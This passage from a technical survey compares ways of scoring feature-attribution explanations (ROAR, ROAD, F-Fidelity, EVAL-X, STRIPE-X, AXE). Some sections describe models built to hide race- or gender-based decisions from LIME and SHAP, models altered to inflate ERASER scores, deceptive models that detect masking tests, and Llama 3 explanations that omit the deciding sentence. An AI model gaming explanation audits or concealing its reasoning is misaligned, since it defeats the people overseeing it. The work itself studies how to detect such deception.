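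| Retraining vs. no retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Retraining vs. no retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When deleted pixels were filled with a constant value, the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients was the worst of four variants if the test deleted the most important pixels first, and the best if it deleted the least important first. With ROAD's filler, it was the best in both orders.

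ROAD skips retraining because it gives nearly the same ranking with or without it, as the last two rows show. ROAD took 33 seconds to score one method, 99 percent less than ROAR's 3,903 seconds.

Agreement between two versions of a test doesn't prove that either is right. ROAD's filler also restores some of the information the test is meant to delete, because neighboring pixels resemble each other. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that both ROAR and ROAD have a persistent bias toward blurry maps. This is probably because surrounding pixels can be used to estimate an isolated missing pixel but not the middle of a large hole.

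### F-Fidelity trains once, on random masks

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) handles unfamiliar inputs and revealing masks much as REAL-X does. It fine-tunes the model once on inputs with random parts missing, up to a fraction β of each input. Because these parts are chosen at random, the model can't learn to infer the answer from which ones are missing. The same fine-tuned model then scores every explanation method, whereas ROAR trains new networks for each one.

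The test also stays within the range of this training, because it deletes only a random part of the explanation and never more than the share β of the input. Suppose an image has 1,000 pixels, β is 10 percent and the test normally deletes half of the explanation. It deletes 25 pixels from an explanation of 50, but from one of 500 it deletes 100 instead of 250, because 100 is the limit. One score measures the loss of accuracy from deleting parts of the explanation, which should be large, and a second measures the loss from deleting parts of the rest of the input, which should be small.

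To check the scores, Zheng and colleagues needed explanations whose true ranking they knew, so they added increasing amounts of random noise to an established method's importance maps. The map with the least noise should rank first. They scored the maps at every explanation size from 5 to 95 percent. The table shows how closely the deletion test's ranking matched the true one on two sets of small photographs, where 1 is a perfect match and −1 is the exact reverse. Grad-CAM marks image regions using a late layer of the network.

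| Data and original maps | Simple deletion | ROAR | Partial deletion, no fine-tuning | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, ROAR ranked the maps in almost exactly reverse order, with pure noise near the top. F-Fidelity is the only score that never reversed the order. But deleting only part of the explanation did as well in three of the four rows, so fine-tuning made a clear difference only in the hardest case. Every score ranked these maps correctly when it deleted the least important pixels first. On short texts labeled by sentiment, even simple deletion got the order right.

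This is good evidence that F-Fidelity can detect added noise, but weaker evidence that it can rank two different methods, because their errors may not resemble noise.

Zheng and colleagues also prove that the deletion score can reveal the right explanation size under idealized conditions. Their theorem assumes that the features fall into tiers of equal influence and that the explanation ranks them correctly. Suppose the most influential tier has 250 of the 1,000 pixels, with the same settings as before. At an explanation size of 200 or 250, the test deletes 100 pixels, all from that tier. At 500, it still deletes 100, but only about half are from that tier, so the score is lower. The size at which the score begins to fall is the size of the tier. With these settings, the theorem can't be used to locate a tier of fewer than 200 pixels, because the number of deleted pixels keeps growing until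 the explanation size reaches 200.

### Keeping features before retraining

Negative scores are another possible cause of the poor results of Integrated Gradients under ROAR, according to *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026). Many methods give a feature a negative score if it speaks against the predicted class. ROAR deletes the features with the highest scores first, so those with negative scores stay in the image even though they can be very informative.

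For example, fur may raise a model's internal score for "cat" but raise the one for "dog" even more. The probability of "cat" then falls, so fur gets a negative score in a picture of a cat. After ROAR deletes the features with positive scores, the new network can still use the fur to recognize cats. The masks of L2X, INVASE and REAL-X don't have this problem because they have no negative values.

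Cai and colleagues propose keeping the highest-scoring features, deleting the rest and then retraining. With this method, high accuracy indicates a good explanation. Their faster version, KAFT-C, updates only the model's last layer, using 10 percent of the training images and 10 percent of the usual number of passes. It is 100 times faster than full retraining, and the resulting model stays closer to the original because its other layers don't change.

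Cai and colleagues compared plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients on three image datasets, deleting 90 percent of each image. When they deleted the top features and retrained the network (ROAR), all three methods did worse than random, and their ranking varied by dataset. When they kept the top features instead, Integrated Gradients came first on every dataset, whether they retrained the whole network, fine-tuned it or updated only the last layer.

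The ImageNet experiments measured the area between two accuracy curves, one for keeping the top features and one for deleting the features with the largest scores, positive or negative. A large area means the method separates useful features from useless ones. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network and SwinT is a transformer.

| Explanation method | ResNet-50 | SwinT |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 2.8 | −5.0 |
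| SmoothGrad | 9.6 | 14.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 21.5 | 3.3 |
| Integrated Gradients with added noise | 30.1 | 30.1 |

Integrated Gradients does well on one network and is close to random on the other. One explanation Cai and colleagues consider is that opposite effects cancel along its path from a blank image to the real one. For the function (x1 − x2)², the method gives both features a score of zero at (1, 1), because the function is zero along the whole path from (0, 0). Adding noise moves the path off this line, which shows that both features matter.

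Cai and colleagues judge their test partly by whether it favors the method with the strongest theory behind it, so the test is less useful as independent evidence for Integrated Gradients. Keeping features also doesn't prevent the network from using information in the mask's shape. A mask whose shape reveals the label now raises an explanation's score instead of lowering it. Inflated scores are the more serious risk with a trained selector, which may have learned to encode the label in the mask.

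### Different fillers, different winners

The scores also depend on what replaces the deleted features, just as explanation sizes do. Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, tested this on nine datasets of images, sounds and EEG recordings of brain activity. They compared zeros, an extension of ROAD's interpolation and their own method, AIM. AIM makes an adversarial copy of each input, with small changes chosen to make the model fail, and replaces the selected features with their values from this copy. The researchers set the changes just large enough that replacing every feature lowers accuracy to about chance.

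Each explanation method's score is the area between the accuracy curves for deleting the least and the most important features first. The table lists the most faithful method according to each test. "Absolute" means that the map ignores the sign of each value.

| Data | AIM | Interpolation | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | SmoothGrad-CAM++ | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM |
| Sound waves | absolute gradients | absolute Integrated Gradients | absolute Integrated Gradients |
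| Sound spectrograms | absolute SmoothGrad | gradients | SmoothGrad |
| EEG, by electrode | SmoothGrad-Squared | Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients |
| EEG, by time | SmoothGrad-Squared | absolute gradient × input | Integrated Gradients |
| EEG, by frequency | gradients | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad |

The top-scoring method under AIM was never the top-scoring method under either of the other two fillers. For images this matters little, because the winner under AIM scored 0.538 and Grad-CAM 0.533, while scores varied by about 0.1 between datasets and models. But for spectrograms, plain gradients scored 0.657 with interpolation and 0.003 with AIM, about the same as a random ranking. The choice of filler alone could therefore lead a researcher to judge the same maps the best available or worthless.

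Hsieh and colleagues ran two checks on the fillers. The first used a random ranking, which should score zero because its order is unrelated to importance. It scored 0.126 for EEG by time with zeros and 0.088 for spectrograms with interpolation, but its average with AIM was never above 0.003. The second tested whether deleting the most important features first ranks the methods in the same order as deleting the least important first. Of 48 combinations of data and model, AIM was the most consistent in 30, interpolation in 10 and zeros in 8, but on ImageNet interpolation was more consistent than AIM for all three models.

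AIM may have its own bias, toward maps based on absolute or squared gradients. Its adversarial copy shifts each feature in the direction that increases the model's error, and for small shifts the increase is roughly proportional to the absolute gradient. These maps therefore come close to predicting the increase directly, and they scored best in four of the six rows. Only tests with known relevant features could show whether the maps that score best on AIM are better explanations, and Hsieh and colleagues list such tests as future work.

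### AXE scores explanations without masking

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, reject the idea that an output's sensitivity to changed inputs measures the quality of an explanation. They propose three principles for a good score:

- **Local contextualization:** the best explanation can differ between instances, so a score shouldn't compare them all with one fixed answer.
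- **Model relativism:** the best explanation can differ between models, even for the same instance.
- **On-manifold evaluation:** the score shouldn't depend on how the model behaves on unrealistic inputs.

Masking tests usually violate the third. They can also favor explanation methods that work the same way as the test. LIME, for instance, fits a linear model to the outputs around an instance, so it does well on a score that measures how good that fit is.

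Their own score, AXE, uses only real instances. For each one, it finds the k other instances most similar on the n features that are most important according to the explanation. It then guesses the model's prediction for the original instance from the model's predictions for these neighbors. The score is the share of correct guesses. In effect, AXE estimates the model's output from x_S alone, which is close to the formal aim of masking-based explanations.

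Suppose a model predicts 1 whenever x1 is positive and ignores x2, and the instance is (2, 2). Small changes to x1 don't alter the prediction, so a test based on small changes rates neither feature as important. AXE ranks x1 above x2 because instances with x1 near 2 all have the prediction 1, whereas those with x2 near 2 have a mixture of 0 and 1.

The main experiment uses models built to mislead LIME and SHAP. These models base their predictions for real people on a protected attribute such as race or gender, but use a harmless feature for the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP generates, so the explanation hides the discrimination. Rawal and colleagues built ten such models from data on credit and crime, then checked whether each score ranked the true explanation above the false one. A score based on changing the important features failed for 3 of the 10 models, and one based on changing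 the unimportant features failed for 7, a combined error rate of 50 percent, while AXE made no errors. For one credit model, the score based on changing the important features was 0.032 for the true explanation and 0.148 for the false one, while the AXE scores were 1.00 and 0.68.

The best defense of masking tests is that AXE can't determine which features a model uses. It never runs the model on a changed input, so it measures only which features are associated with the model's predictions. If the blood pressure readings from a patient's two arms were always identical, AXE would score both readings the same, even if the model used only the left one. Changing one reading and leaving the other alone would show which one the model uses. Two models that agree on all the available data also get identical AXE scores for every explanation, even if one uses the left arm and the other the right.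 AXE can therefore distinguish models only where their predictions differ, although *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for choosing between models that predict similarly but work differently.

The objection about unrealistic inputs is also much weaker if the model has trained on masked inputs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires this for a masking test to be valid. INVASE and REAL-X train their predictors on masked instances, and F-Fidelity fine-tunes its model on them. A mask much sparser than those used in training is still unfamiliar to the model, however. Training on masked inputs also doesn't make the test reliable for a deliberately deceptive model, which can detect the test if it isn't fine-tuned and becomes a different model if it is.

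The choice between AXE and a masking test therefore depends on what the reader wants to know, as does the earlier choice between conditional and interventional explanations.

### Explanations of different sizes

An explanation that includes the whole input has perfect sufficiency, and its comprehensiveness is usually close to the maximum because deleting it leaves nothing. Larger explanations generally score better on both measures, so a method's single score can be high because its explanations are large rather than well selected.

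Comparing deletions of different sizes can be misleading. In the invented goldfish example, deleting the top 20 percent in the explanation's order lowers the probability to 0.50, while deleting 60 percent at random lowers it to 0.45. Someone who compared only these two results would prefer the random selection, although deleting 60 percent in the explanation's order lowers the probability to 0.20.

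A similar problem arises when tests use importance scores as degrees of masking. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) argues that common tests can penalize a method just because masking by its scores removes a different amount of information from the text. It corrects for this by adjusting the results for the expected loss.

One solution is to compare whole curves. This is easy for a method that ranks features, because one ranking gives a subset of every size. AXE, for example, computes the area under its score for all values of n. But an area can hide mistakes at individual sizes. In the F-Fidelity experiments with SmoothGrad-Squared on CIFAR-100, simple deletion's agreement with the true order was 0.68 when Zheng and colleagues compared areas, but averaged 0.36 when they compared the maps at each size separately. An area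 also counts sizes that nobody would use, such as an explanation showing 90 percent of a patient's record.

Scores for trained selectors are usually better compared at the same explanation size. INVASE and REAL-X can be trained with several values of λ until their average sizes match, or until there are enough points to plot score against size. Even when the averages match, a method can select two features for one patient and ten for another. That is a fair advantage if the extra features go to the cases that need them, but the variation in size is worth reporting.

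## Fidelity scores that look for hidden information

A selector can give away the label through its choice of features, which is called encoding. Comparing explanations of the same size doesn't reveal encoding, and neither does retraining a network on the masked instances, because the new network can learn which choices go with which label. Jethani and colleagues therefore proposed EVAL-X, which scores explanations with a predictor that never trains on the selector's masks. Puli and colleagues later showed that some encoding explanations still score well on EVAL-X, and added a term that measures the hidden information directly.

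### EVAL-X

EVAL-X trains its predictor, the evaluator, on coin-flip masks, just as REAL-X does. A perfectly trained evaluator therefore gives the correct p(y | x_S) for every subset S. One evaluator can score any number of explanation methods, because its training doesn't depend on any of them. For each test instance, the evaluator predicts the label from the features that a selector chose.

The score can be the evaluator's accuracy, its AUROC or the average log-likelihood of the labels. Jethani and colleagues used the first two, but the log-likelihood is more sensitive. In the three-bit example, hiding the switch by showing a when c = 1 and b when c = 0 lowers the log-likelihood from −0.325 to −0.441. The accuracy stays at 90 percent, and the AUROC stays at 0.90 because it depends only on how the forecasts rank the instances. On simulated data, Puli and colleagues also found that several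 encoding explanations matched the best possible accuracy and AUROC.

A real evaluator only approximates p(y | x_S). The table shows how this affects the AUROCs on Syn4. The reference is a set of 2,048 networks that Jethani and colleagues trained, one for each subset of features.

| Method | Own predictor | EVAL-X | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 0.782 | 0.774 | 0.798 |
| BASE-X | 0.799 | 0.762 | 0.773 |
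| L2X | 0.752 | 0.742 | 0.759 |
| INVASE | 0.803 | 0.740 | 0.767 |

REAL-X ranks first with both EVAL-X and the separate networks, but INVASE and L2X swap places at the bottom. On Syn4, INVASE's AUROC falls by 0.063 under EVAL-X but by only 0.036 with the separate networks, so more than 40 percent of its apparent encoding was due to evaluator error. On Syn5 and Syn6, the two ways of scoring never differed by more than 0.005.

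On images, hiding each pixel by a coin flip almost never produces a mask as sparse as a typical explanation. *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (2026) trains predictors for arbitrary subsets of features with a method that would produce sparse masks more often. It draws a hiding rate between 0 and 1 for each instance, then hides each feature with that probability, which makes every explanation size equally likely. It also hides everything in an extra 5 percent of cases and shows everything in an extra 15 percent. With 784 pixels, about 3 percent of the masks would show between 1 and 30 pixels.

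A user could also choose k or λ using the EVAL-X score instead of the method's own predictor. But Jethani and colleagues warn that for methods like L2X and INVASE this would depend on imperfect training, because the objective these methods optimize favors encoding.

### Explanations built to score well

In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) tried to make EVAL-X give misleading scores. They used film reviews and a classifier that was 92.5 percent accurate. For each review, they selected the tokens (words or parts of words) most typical of the predicted label in the training data. A token's score was its frequency in reviews with that label divided by its frequency in the others. The explanation used nothing from the classifier except the predicted label.

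| Tokens shown | EVAL-X accuracy | EVAL-X AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5% | 0.692 |
| 5 | 77.6% | 0.865 |
| 10 | 83.7% | 0.912 |
| 20 | 89.4% | 0.931 |
| 100 | 92.4% | 0.935 |

Hsia and colleagues count EVAL-X as detecting encoding if the score drops by more than 10 percent. By this standard, it detects encoding in the explanations with one or five tokens but misses it in those with ten or more. The ten-token result is close to the threshold, and accuracy varied by about five points between evaluators trained with different random seeds, so some of these evaluators would probably have detected the encoding at ten tokens.

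The evaluator's predictions from these explanations may be correct, since a review with ten words of praise usually is positive. The fault lies in the selector, which leaves out any criticism in the same review. This makes it a case of prediction-based encoding.

Hsia and colleagues' other attack exploits the evaluator's errors. An attacker with access to the evaluator can search a review for a single token that makes the evaluator output the predicted label. EVAL-X accuracy then equals the classifier's accuracy. To test the attack without access, they trained four imitations of the evaluator and chose one token per review by a vote among the imitations. These tokens gave an EVAL-X accuracy of 84.0 percent, while the labels they were meant to convey were 89.0 percent accurate.

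Scoring by accuracy makes this attack easier than it should be, because a prediction counts as fully correct even if a comma only moves the evaluator's forecast from 0.50 to 0.51. An attack that used only such tokens would have an average log-likelihood of about −0.673, barely better than the −0.693 for guessing. Hsia and colleagues measured accuracy and AUROC, so their results don't show how well the attack works against a log-likelihood score.

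They also attacked ERASER's sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores, this time by changing the model. They added a detector that recognizes whether an input is a full text, an explanation alone or a text without its explanation. The changed model treats full texts as before, but it gives the original class a probability of one when it receives the explanation alone and zero when the explanation is missing. On film reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness of explanations based on attention weights from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the model's accuracy on full reviews. This change doesn't affect EVAL-X because EVAL-X never runs the original model on masked text.

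Scores for the explanations that language models write for their own predictions can have similar weaknesses. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) examines a test that inserts words into a text and checks whether the explanation mentions the inserted words that changed the prediction. A model that guesses at random and repeats the whole input as its explanation gets a perfect score.

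### Weak and strong detection

Puli and colleagues define two standards for a score. A score *weakly* detects encoding if no encoding explanation can reach the highest possible value. It *strongly* detects encoding if every non-encoding explanation scores higher than every encoding one. Weak detection is enough for a user who can search for the best explanation of any size, but strong detection matters when a size limit prevents explanations from reaching the highest value.

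ROAR meets neither standard, and neither does FRESH, a related test for text that removes the selected features instead of masking them. As Puli and colleagues formulate them, both tests give an explanation the best score if the remaining features predict the label no better than guessing.

In the three-bit example, the explanation that hides the switch c shows either a or b. When it shows a, the label follows a, so the leftover bits b and c don't help predict the label. The same holds with a and b exchanged. Predicting the label from the leftover bits is therefore no better than guessing, so the explanation gets the best possible score without ever showing c.

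EVAL-X with the log-likelihood is a weak detector. Its highest value is the log-likelihood of the label given the full instance, and an explanation reaches it only if p(y | x_S) = p(y | x) for practically every instance. The visible values then predict the label as well as the full instance does. Because the full instance determines what the selector chooses, learning that choice can't improve the prediction, so there is no encoding.

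But EVAL-X isn't a strong detector. If only one bit can be shown, no explanation reaches −0.325. Always showing a scores −0.611 and always showing c scores −0.693. Neither can encode anything, because the choice is the same for every instance. The explanation that switches between a and b does encode, but scores −0.441, the highest of the three.

### STRIPE-X subtracts the hidden information

Puli and colleagues correct this with STRIPE-X, which is the EVAL-X log-likelihood minus a penalty:

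STRIPE-X = E[log p(y | x_S)] − α φ,

φ = E[I(E_S ; y | x_S)].

E_S again indicates whether the selector chose exactly the subset S. The information term φ is the average amount of information this choice gives about the label beyond what the visible values give. It is a conditional mutual information, and it is zero exactly when the explanation isn't encoding.

For the explanation that switches between a and b, suppose that the visible value is a = 1. On its own, this gives y = 1 a probability of 0.7, which corresponds to an entropy of 0.611. Half of all instances with a = 1 also have c = 1. The selector shows a in these, and the probability is 0.9, with an entropy of 0.325. In the other half it would show b instead, and a then says nothing about the label, so the entropy is 0.693. The information term is the average reduction:

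0.611 − (0.325 + 0.693) / 2 ≈ 0.102.

By symmetry, the result is the same for every other visible value. The table compares this explanation with four others, including the earlier code from joint training.

| Explanation | EVAL-X | φ | STRIPE-X, α = 1 | STRIPE-X, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c with a if c = 1; c with b if c = 0 | −0.325 | 0 | −0.325 | −0.325 |
| a if c = 1; b if c = 0 | −0.441 | 0.102 | −0.543 | −0.747 |
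| a, always | −0.611 | 0 | −0.611 | −0.611 |
| nothing if y is probably 1; a if y is probably 0 | −0.652 | 0.327 | −0.979 | −1.633 |
| c, always | −0.693 | 0 | −0.693 | −0.693 |

At α = 1, the explanation that hides the switch still scores higher than always showing a. It scores lower than always showing a when α exceeds about 1.7. When α exceeds about 2.5, it also scores lower than always showing c, so it scores lowest of the three explanations that show one bit.

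For any given encoding explanation, a large enough α has this effect. An explanation without encoding has an EVAL-X score of at least −H(y), the score for guessing from the overall label frequencies, because its forecasts are correct and visible values can only add information. No explanation scores above −H(y | x). These limits differ by I(x ; y), so a penalty larger than I(x ; y) pushes an explanation below −H(y). Any α above I(x ; y) / φ is therefore enough. In the three-bit example, this bound is 0.368 / 0.102, or about 3.6, somewhat more than the 2.5 needed.

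The proof also provides a test for a single explanation method. If the method's STRIPE-X score is below −H(y) and the estimates are right, the method must be encoding.

Estimating φ requires a second network, which predicts whether the selector chose S, first from the visible values alone and then from the visible values and the label. With a = 1 visible, the chance that the selector chose a is 0.5. Adding the label changes this to 0.64 if y = 1 and 0.17 if y = 0. The average KL divergence between the predictions with and without the label is again 0.102.

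### Tests on images and on a language model

Puli and colleagues tested the scores on the images described earlier, in which a color determines whether the upper or the lower photograph of a cat or dog sets the label. They used α = 20 in all their tests. Higher is better for all three scores in the table. A ROAR score of 0.69 means that the label can only be guessed from the leftover patches.

| Explanation | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
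|---|---|---|---|
| Color and the right photograph | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Lower photograph, always | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Position-based encoding | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| Prediction-based encoding | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| Marginal encoding | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

ROAR can't distinguish two of the encoding explanations from the correct one. EVAL-X ranks the correct explanation first but ranks those same two above the fixed photograph. STRIPE-X scores all three encoding explanations below −0.69, the value of −H(y). It also detected encoding in REAL-X's explanations, which left out the color when they could show only one patch.

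The figures also show how large the estimation errors can be. Color and the right photograph fully determine the label, so a perfect evaluator would score that explanation 0 instead of −0.34. The scores for marginal encoding imply an information term of (0.87 − 0.41) / 20, or 0.023. If the two colors are equally common and the animals are easy to recognize, the true value is about 0.22, nearly ten times as large. With exact estimates, an α of about 2 would have been enough to push this explanation below the line. With the actual estimates, even α = 10 would have given −0.64, which is still above the line.

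The other main test examined explanations by Llama 3, a language model from Meta. Puli and colleagues generated 10,000 short reviews that used one adjective for the writer's day and another for the movie. A second sentence either confirmed this or told the reader to swap the adjectives, so it determined which one described the movie. They asked Llama 3 for the movie's sentiment and the words behind its answer.

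The second sentence of each review determined which adjective described the movie. In over 70 percent of cases, Llama 3 selected that adjective but left out the second sentence. For example, when a review called the day resplendent and the movie hollow, Llama 3 selected only "hollow", and when the second sentence reversed the adjectives, it selected only "resplendent".

The EVAL-X score was −0.497, which alone would not suggest a problem. The information term was 0.114, which brought STRIPE-X down to −2.78, far below −0.69. The prompt may have contributed to the omissions, because it instructed the model to include every word it had looked at but also to select as few words as possible. The result is good evidence that STRIPE-X can detect encoding without information about how a method works. It is much weaker evidence about current language models, which are far more capable than Llama 3.

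### Errors, alpha and the number of masks

A badly trained evaluator can give a high score to an explanation that contains only noise. Puli and colleagues construct an example in which the label depends on two bits, and two further features are noise. The faulty evaluator always predicts 1 from one noise feature and 0 from the other. A selector that infers the label and shows the matching noise feature gets a perfect EVAL-X score of 0. STRIPE-X could still detect the problem, because the second network learns from real labels how strongly the choice of feature depends on them. But that network also makes errors, as the cat and dog images show.

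No single α is large enough for every explanation. Suppose a selector shows the right pair in the three-bit example but drops the switch in a random tenth of instances. Its EVAL-X score is −0.337 and its information term is about 0.0006, so α would have to be almost 600 to push its STRIPE-X score below −0.693. At α = 20, the STRIPE-X score is −0.349 and the encoding is not detected. A user might reasonably prefer this nearly correct explanation to one that always shows c and predicts nothing, but strong detection requires the opposite ranking.

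Shanklin and colleagues distinguish errors in measuring a fixed target from disagreements about what the target should be. A better evaluator reduces the errors, but choosing α is partly a decision about the target, because α sets how much predictive power a user would give up to avoid hidden information. It seems better to report the EVAL-X score and the information term separately, so that readers can choose this trade-off themselves.

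The second network is hard to train when a selector uses many different masks, because it needs many examples of each. In the Llama 3 test, Puli and colleagues kept only the five most common masks, which covered 8,136 of the 10,000 reviews. A selector for 784-pixel images may choose a different mask for almost every image, leaving the network about one example of each. Users also have to train the network again for every explanation method.

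They also describe a version that avoids the retraining. A generative model draws complete instances that match the visible values and a given label, and the selector runs on each one to test whether it produces the same mask. The generative model replaces the second network but may be just as hard to train. With many pixels, the selector would probably almost never produce exactly the same mask twice.

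### Scores that reveal a known label

The importance scores from LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM depend on which class the user selects. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) show in *Don't be fooled* that if the user enters the recorded label as that class, the explanation can reveal it. They call this label leakage. It differs from encoding, in which the selector infers the label from the instance instead of being given it. The selectors of L2X, INVASE and REAL-X use only the instance to explain a prediction, so they can't leak the label in this way.

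The three-bit example shows the effect. The Shapley values given earlier for a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1 (0.3 for a, −0.1 for b and 0.2 for c) explain the class y = 1. For y = 0, every sign is reversed. The two highest features are therefore a and c if the recorded label is 1, but b and c if it is 0. The first pair gives the label a probability of 0.9, and the second gives it 0.5, although the full instance gives y = 0 only 0.1. The expected log-likelihood is

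0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.5 ≈ −0.164,

and it is the same for every other instance. Two features thus appear to predict the label better than all three, which score −0.325. The extra predictive power comes from the label that the user entered.

Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath give a hospital example with invented figures. A patient's discharge note includes the words "denies chest pain", and the chance of readmission given the whole note is 55 percent. If the patient was readmitted, the explanation may leave out "denies", and the chance given the remaining words may be 80 percent.

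Using the predicted class instead of the recorded label prevents leakage on average, because the prediction depends only on the instance. But the explanation can still exaggerate the support for that class. If a model gives a patient a 52 percent risk of death, a doctor who reads only the passages that support a prediction of death will miss the evidence against it.

Their remedy is to value a subset by how well it preserves the whole forecast:

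v(S) = −KL(p(y | x) ‖ p(y | x_S)).

SHAP-KL computes Shapley values from v, and FastSHAP-KL trains a network to estimate them in one pass. For a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1, the values are 0.34 for a, −0.18 for b and 0.21 for c, whichever label occurred. Keeping the top two features, a and c, gives an expected log-likelihood of −0.325, the same as the full instance gives.

They tested ten methods on three medical datasets: heart recordings (ECGs) for detecting a conduction fault, eye images for grading diabetic eye disease, and discharge notes for predicting readmission within 30 days. An evaluator trained on random masks scored the top features of each explanation at every size from 0 to 100 percent of the input.

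On all three datasets, many of the class-dependent methods scored higher for the recorded label with part of the input than with all of it. SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL generally didn't, although each slightly exceeded the full-input score on one dataset. With a perfect evaluator, that would be impossible for these two methods, so the amount by which they exceeded it roughly indicates the evaluator's error. The other methods exceeded it by more, probably mainly because of leakage.

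The next table gives the average log-likelihoods when the class-dependent methods explain the predicted class instead. SHAP-S is SHAP run on the evaluator, so it is the closest counterpart to SHAP-KL.

| Method | ECGs | Eye images | Discharge notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP-KL | −0.073 | −1.596 | −0.618 |
| SHAP-S | −0.095 | −1.623 | −0.614 |
| FastSHAP-KL | −0.075 | −1.400 | −0.634 |
| FastSHAP | −0.088 | −1.851 | −0.627 |
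| REAL-X | −0.068 | −1.879 | failed to train |
| LIME | −0.095 | −1.594 | −0.614 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.069 | −1.988 | not tested |

The KL versions beat their counterparts on ECGs and eye images but not on discharge notes, where all the differences are small. In theory, the best ranking for this score must take the whole forecast into account, but none of these methods maximizes the score directly. REAL-X has the best result on ECGs and nearly the worst on eye images.

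Explaining one class is still useful when the user chooses the same class for every instance. For example, a chemist may want to know which features help molecules stop bacteria from growing. The chemist would choose that outcome as the class for every molecule, so the choice reveals nothing about any particular one.

Avoiding label leakage doesn't prevent encoding. If a user keeps only SHAP-KL's top feature in the three-bit example, the explanation shows a when c = 1 and b when c = 0. This is the encoding explanation that scored −0.441 on EVAL-X.

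## The methods compared on the same data

Ellinson and colleagues compared six methods for explaining single predictions on Syn1 to Syn6 under the same conditions. Each method trained on 10,000 instances and explained another 10,000, and the researchers repeated every experiment 20 times. The table gives the median true positive rate and then the median false discovery rate, both in percent.

| Set | Hide&Seek | REAL-X | INVASE | L2X | SHAP | LIME |
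|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syn1 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 9 | 100 / 0 | 30 / 70 | 64 / 36 | 19 / 81 |
| Syn2 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 4 | 100 / 0 | 75 / 25 | 95 / 5 | 100 / 0 |
| Syn3 | 99 / 0 | 82 / 1 | 91 / 0 | 43 / 57 | 92 / 8 | 96 / 4 |
| Syn4 | 99 / 4 | 98 / 15 | 90 / 4 | 44 / 65 | 72 / 38 | 54 / 51 |
| Syn5 | 97 / 3 | 88 / 9 | 83 / 1 | 53 / 57 | 74 / 38 | 50 / 54 |
| Syn6 | 98 / 4 | 91 / 4 | 90 / 9 | 53 / 47 | 72 / 28 | 51 / 49 |

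L2X, SHAP and LIME need a fixed k, which Ellinson and colleagues set to the largest number of relevant features that any instance in each set has. That is 2 for Syn1, 4 for Syn2 and Syn3, and 5 for the rest. This choice helps the three methods on the first three sets but hurts them on Syn4 and Syn5, where half of the instances need fewer features. Still, the excess k explains little of SHAP's error. With k = 3, its false discovery rate on Syn4 falls only from 38 to 34 percent, and it finds fewer than half of the relevant features.

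SHAP and LIME also explained trained models (boosted decision trees for SHAP, a neural network for LIME), so any mistakes in those models count against the two methods in this comparison.

A random forest, used as a global method, found every relevant feature in Syn1 to Syn3 and selected no irrelevant ones. In Syn4 to Syn6, it found 60 to 67 percent of the relevant features, and 40 percent of the features it selected were irrelevant.

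Ellinson and colleagues also ran each method once on 1,000,000 training instances, which helps to show whether poor results come from too little data or from the methods themselves. INVASE's true positive rates on Syn4 to Syn6 stayed at 90, 84 and 90 percent. Encoding would produce this result, because more data doesn't make it worthwhile to show the switch. LIME's results on these sets barely changed either. SHAP improved from 64 to 98 percent on Syn1 but still found only 70 to 76 percent of the relevant features on the sets with a switch. L2X improved greatly, which suggests that its poor results in the table come from something other than its objective.

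### Why the published figures disagree

In 2021, Jethani and colleagues tested three of these methods on the same rules, with the same numbers of training and test instances. Their figures are shown here next to the newer ones, again with the true positive rate first.

| Method | Syn4, Jethani | Syn4, Ellinson | Syn5, Jethani | Syn5, Ellinson | Syn6, Jethani | Syn6, Ellinson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
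| REAL-X | 98.4 / 10.7 | 98 / 15 | 96.7 / 6.3 | 88 / 9 | 93.5 / 2.6 | 91 / 4 |
| INVASE | 80.6 / 1.3 | 90 / 4 | 80.4 / 3.1 | 83 / 1 | 86.3 / 1.1 | 90 / 9 |
| L2X | 78.5 / 22.0 | 44 / 65 | 81.1 / 20.2 | 53 / 57 | 81.0 / 19.0 | 53 / 47 |

The two papers' results for REAL-X and INVASE differ by ten points at most, but their results for L2X differ much more. On Syn4, L2X found 78.5 percent of the relevant features with a false discovery rate of 22 percent in one paper, and 44 percent with a false discovery rate of 65 percent in the other.

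A comparison with random guessing helps explain this. Five features drawn at random from eleven include, on average, 5/11 (45 percent) of the relevant ones. On Syn4, four of the eleven features are relevant on average, so an average of 7/11 (64 percent) of a random selection is irrelevant, whatever its size. The next table compares both papers' L2X results on Syn4 with these values and adds a rerun by Oosterhuis and colleagues.

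| Test of L2X on Syn4 | k | Training instances | L2X | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jethani | 4 | 10,000 | 78.5 / 22.0 | 36 / 64 |
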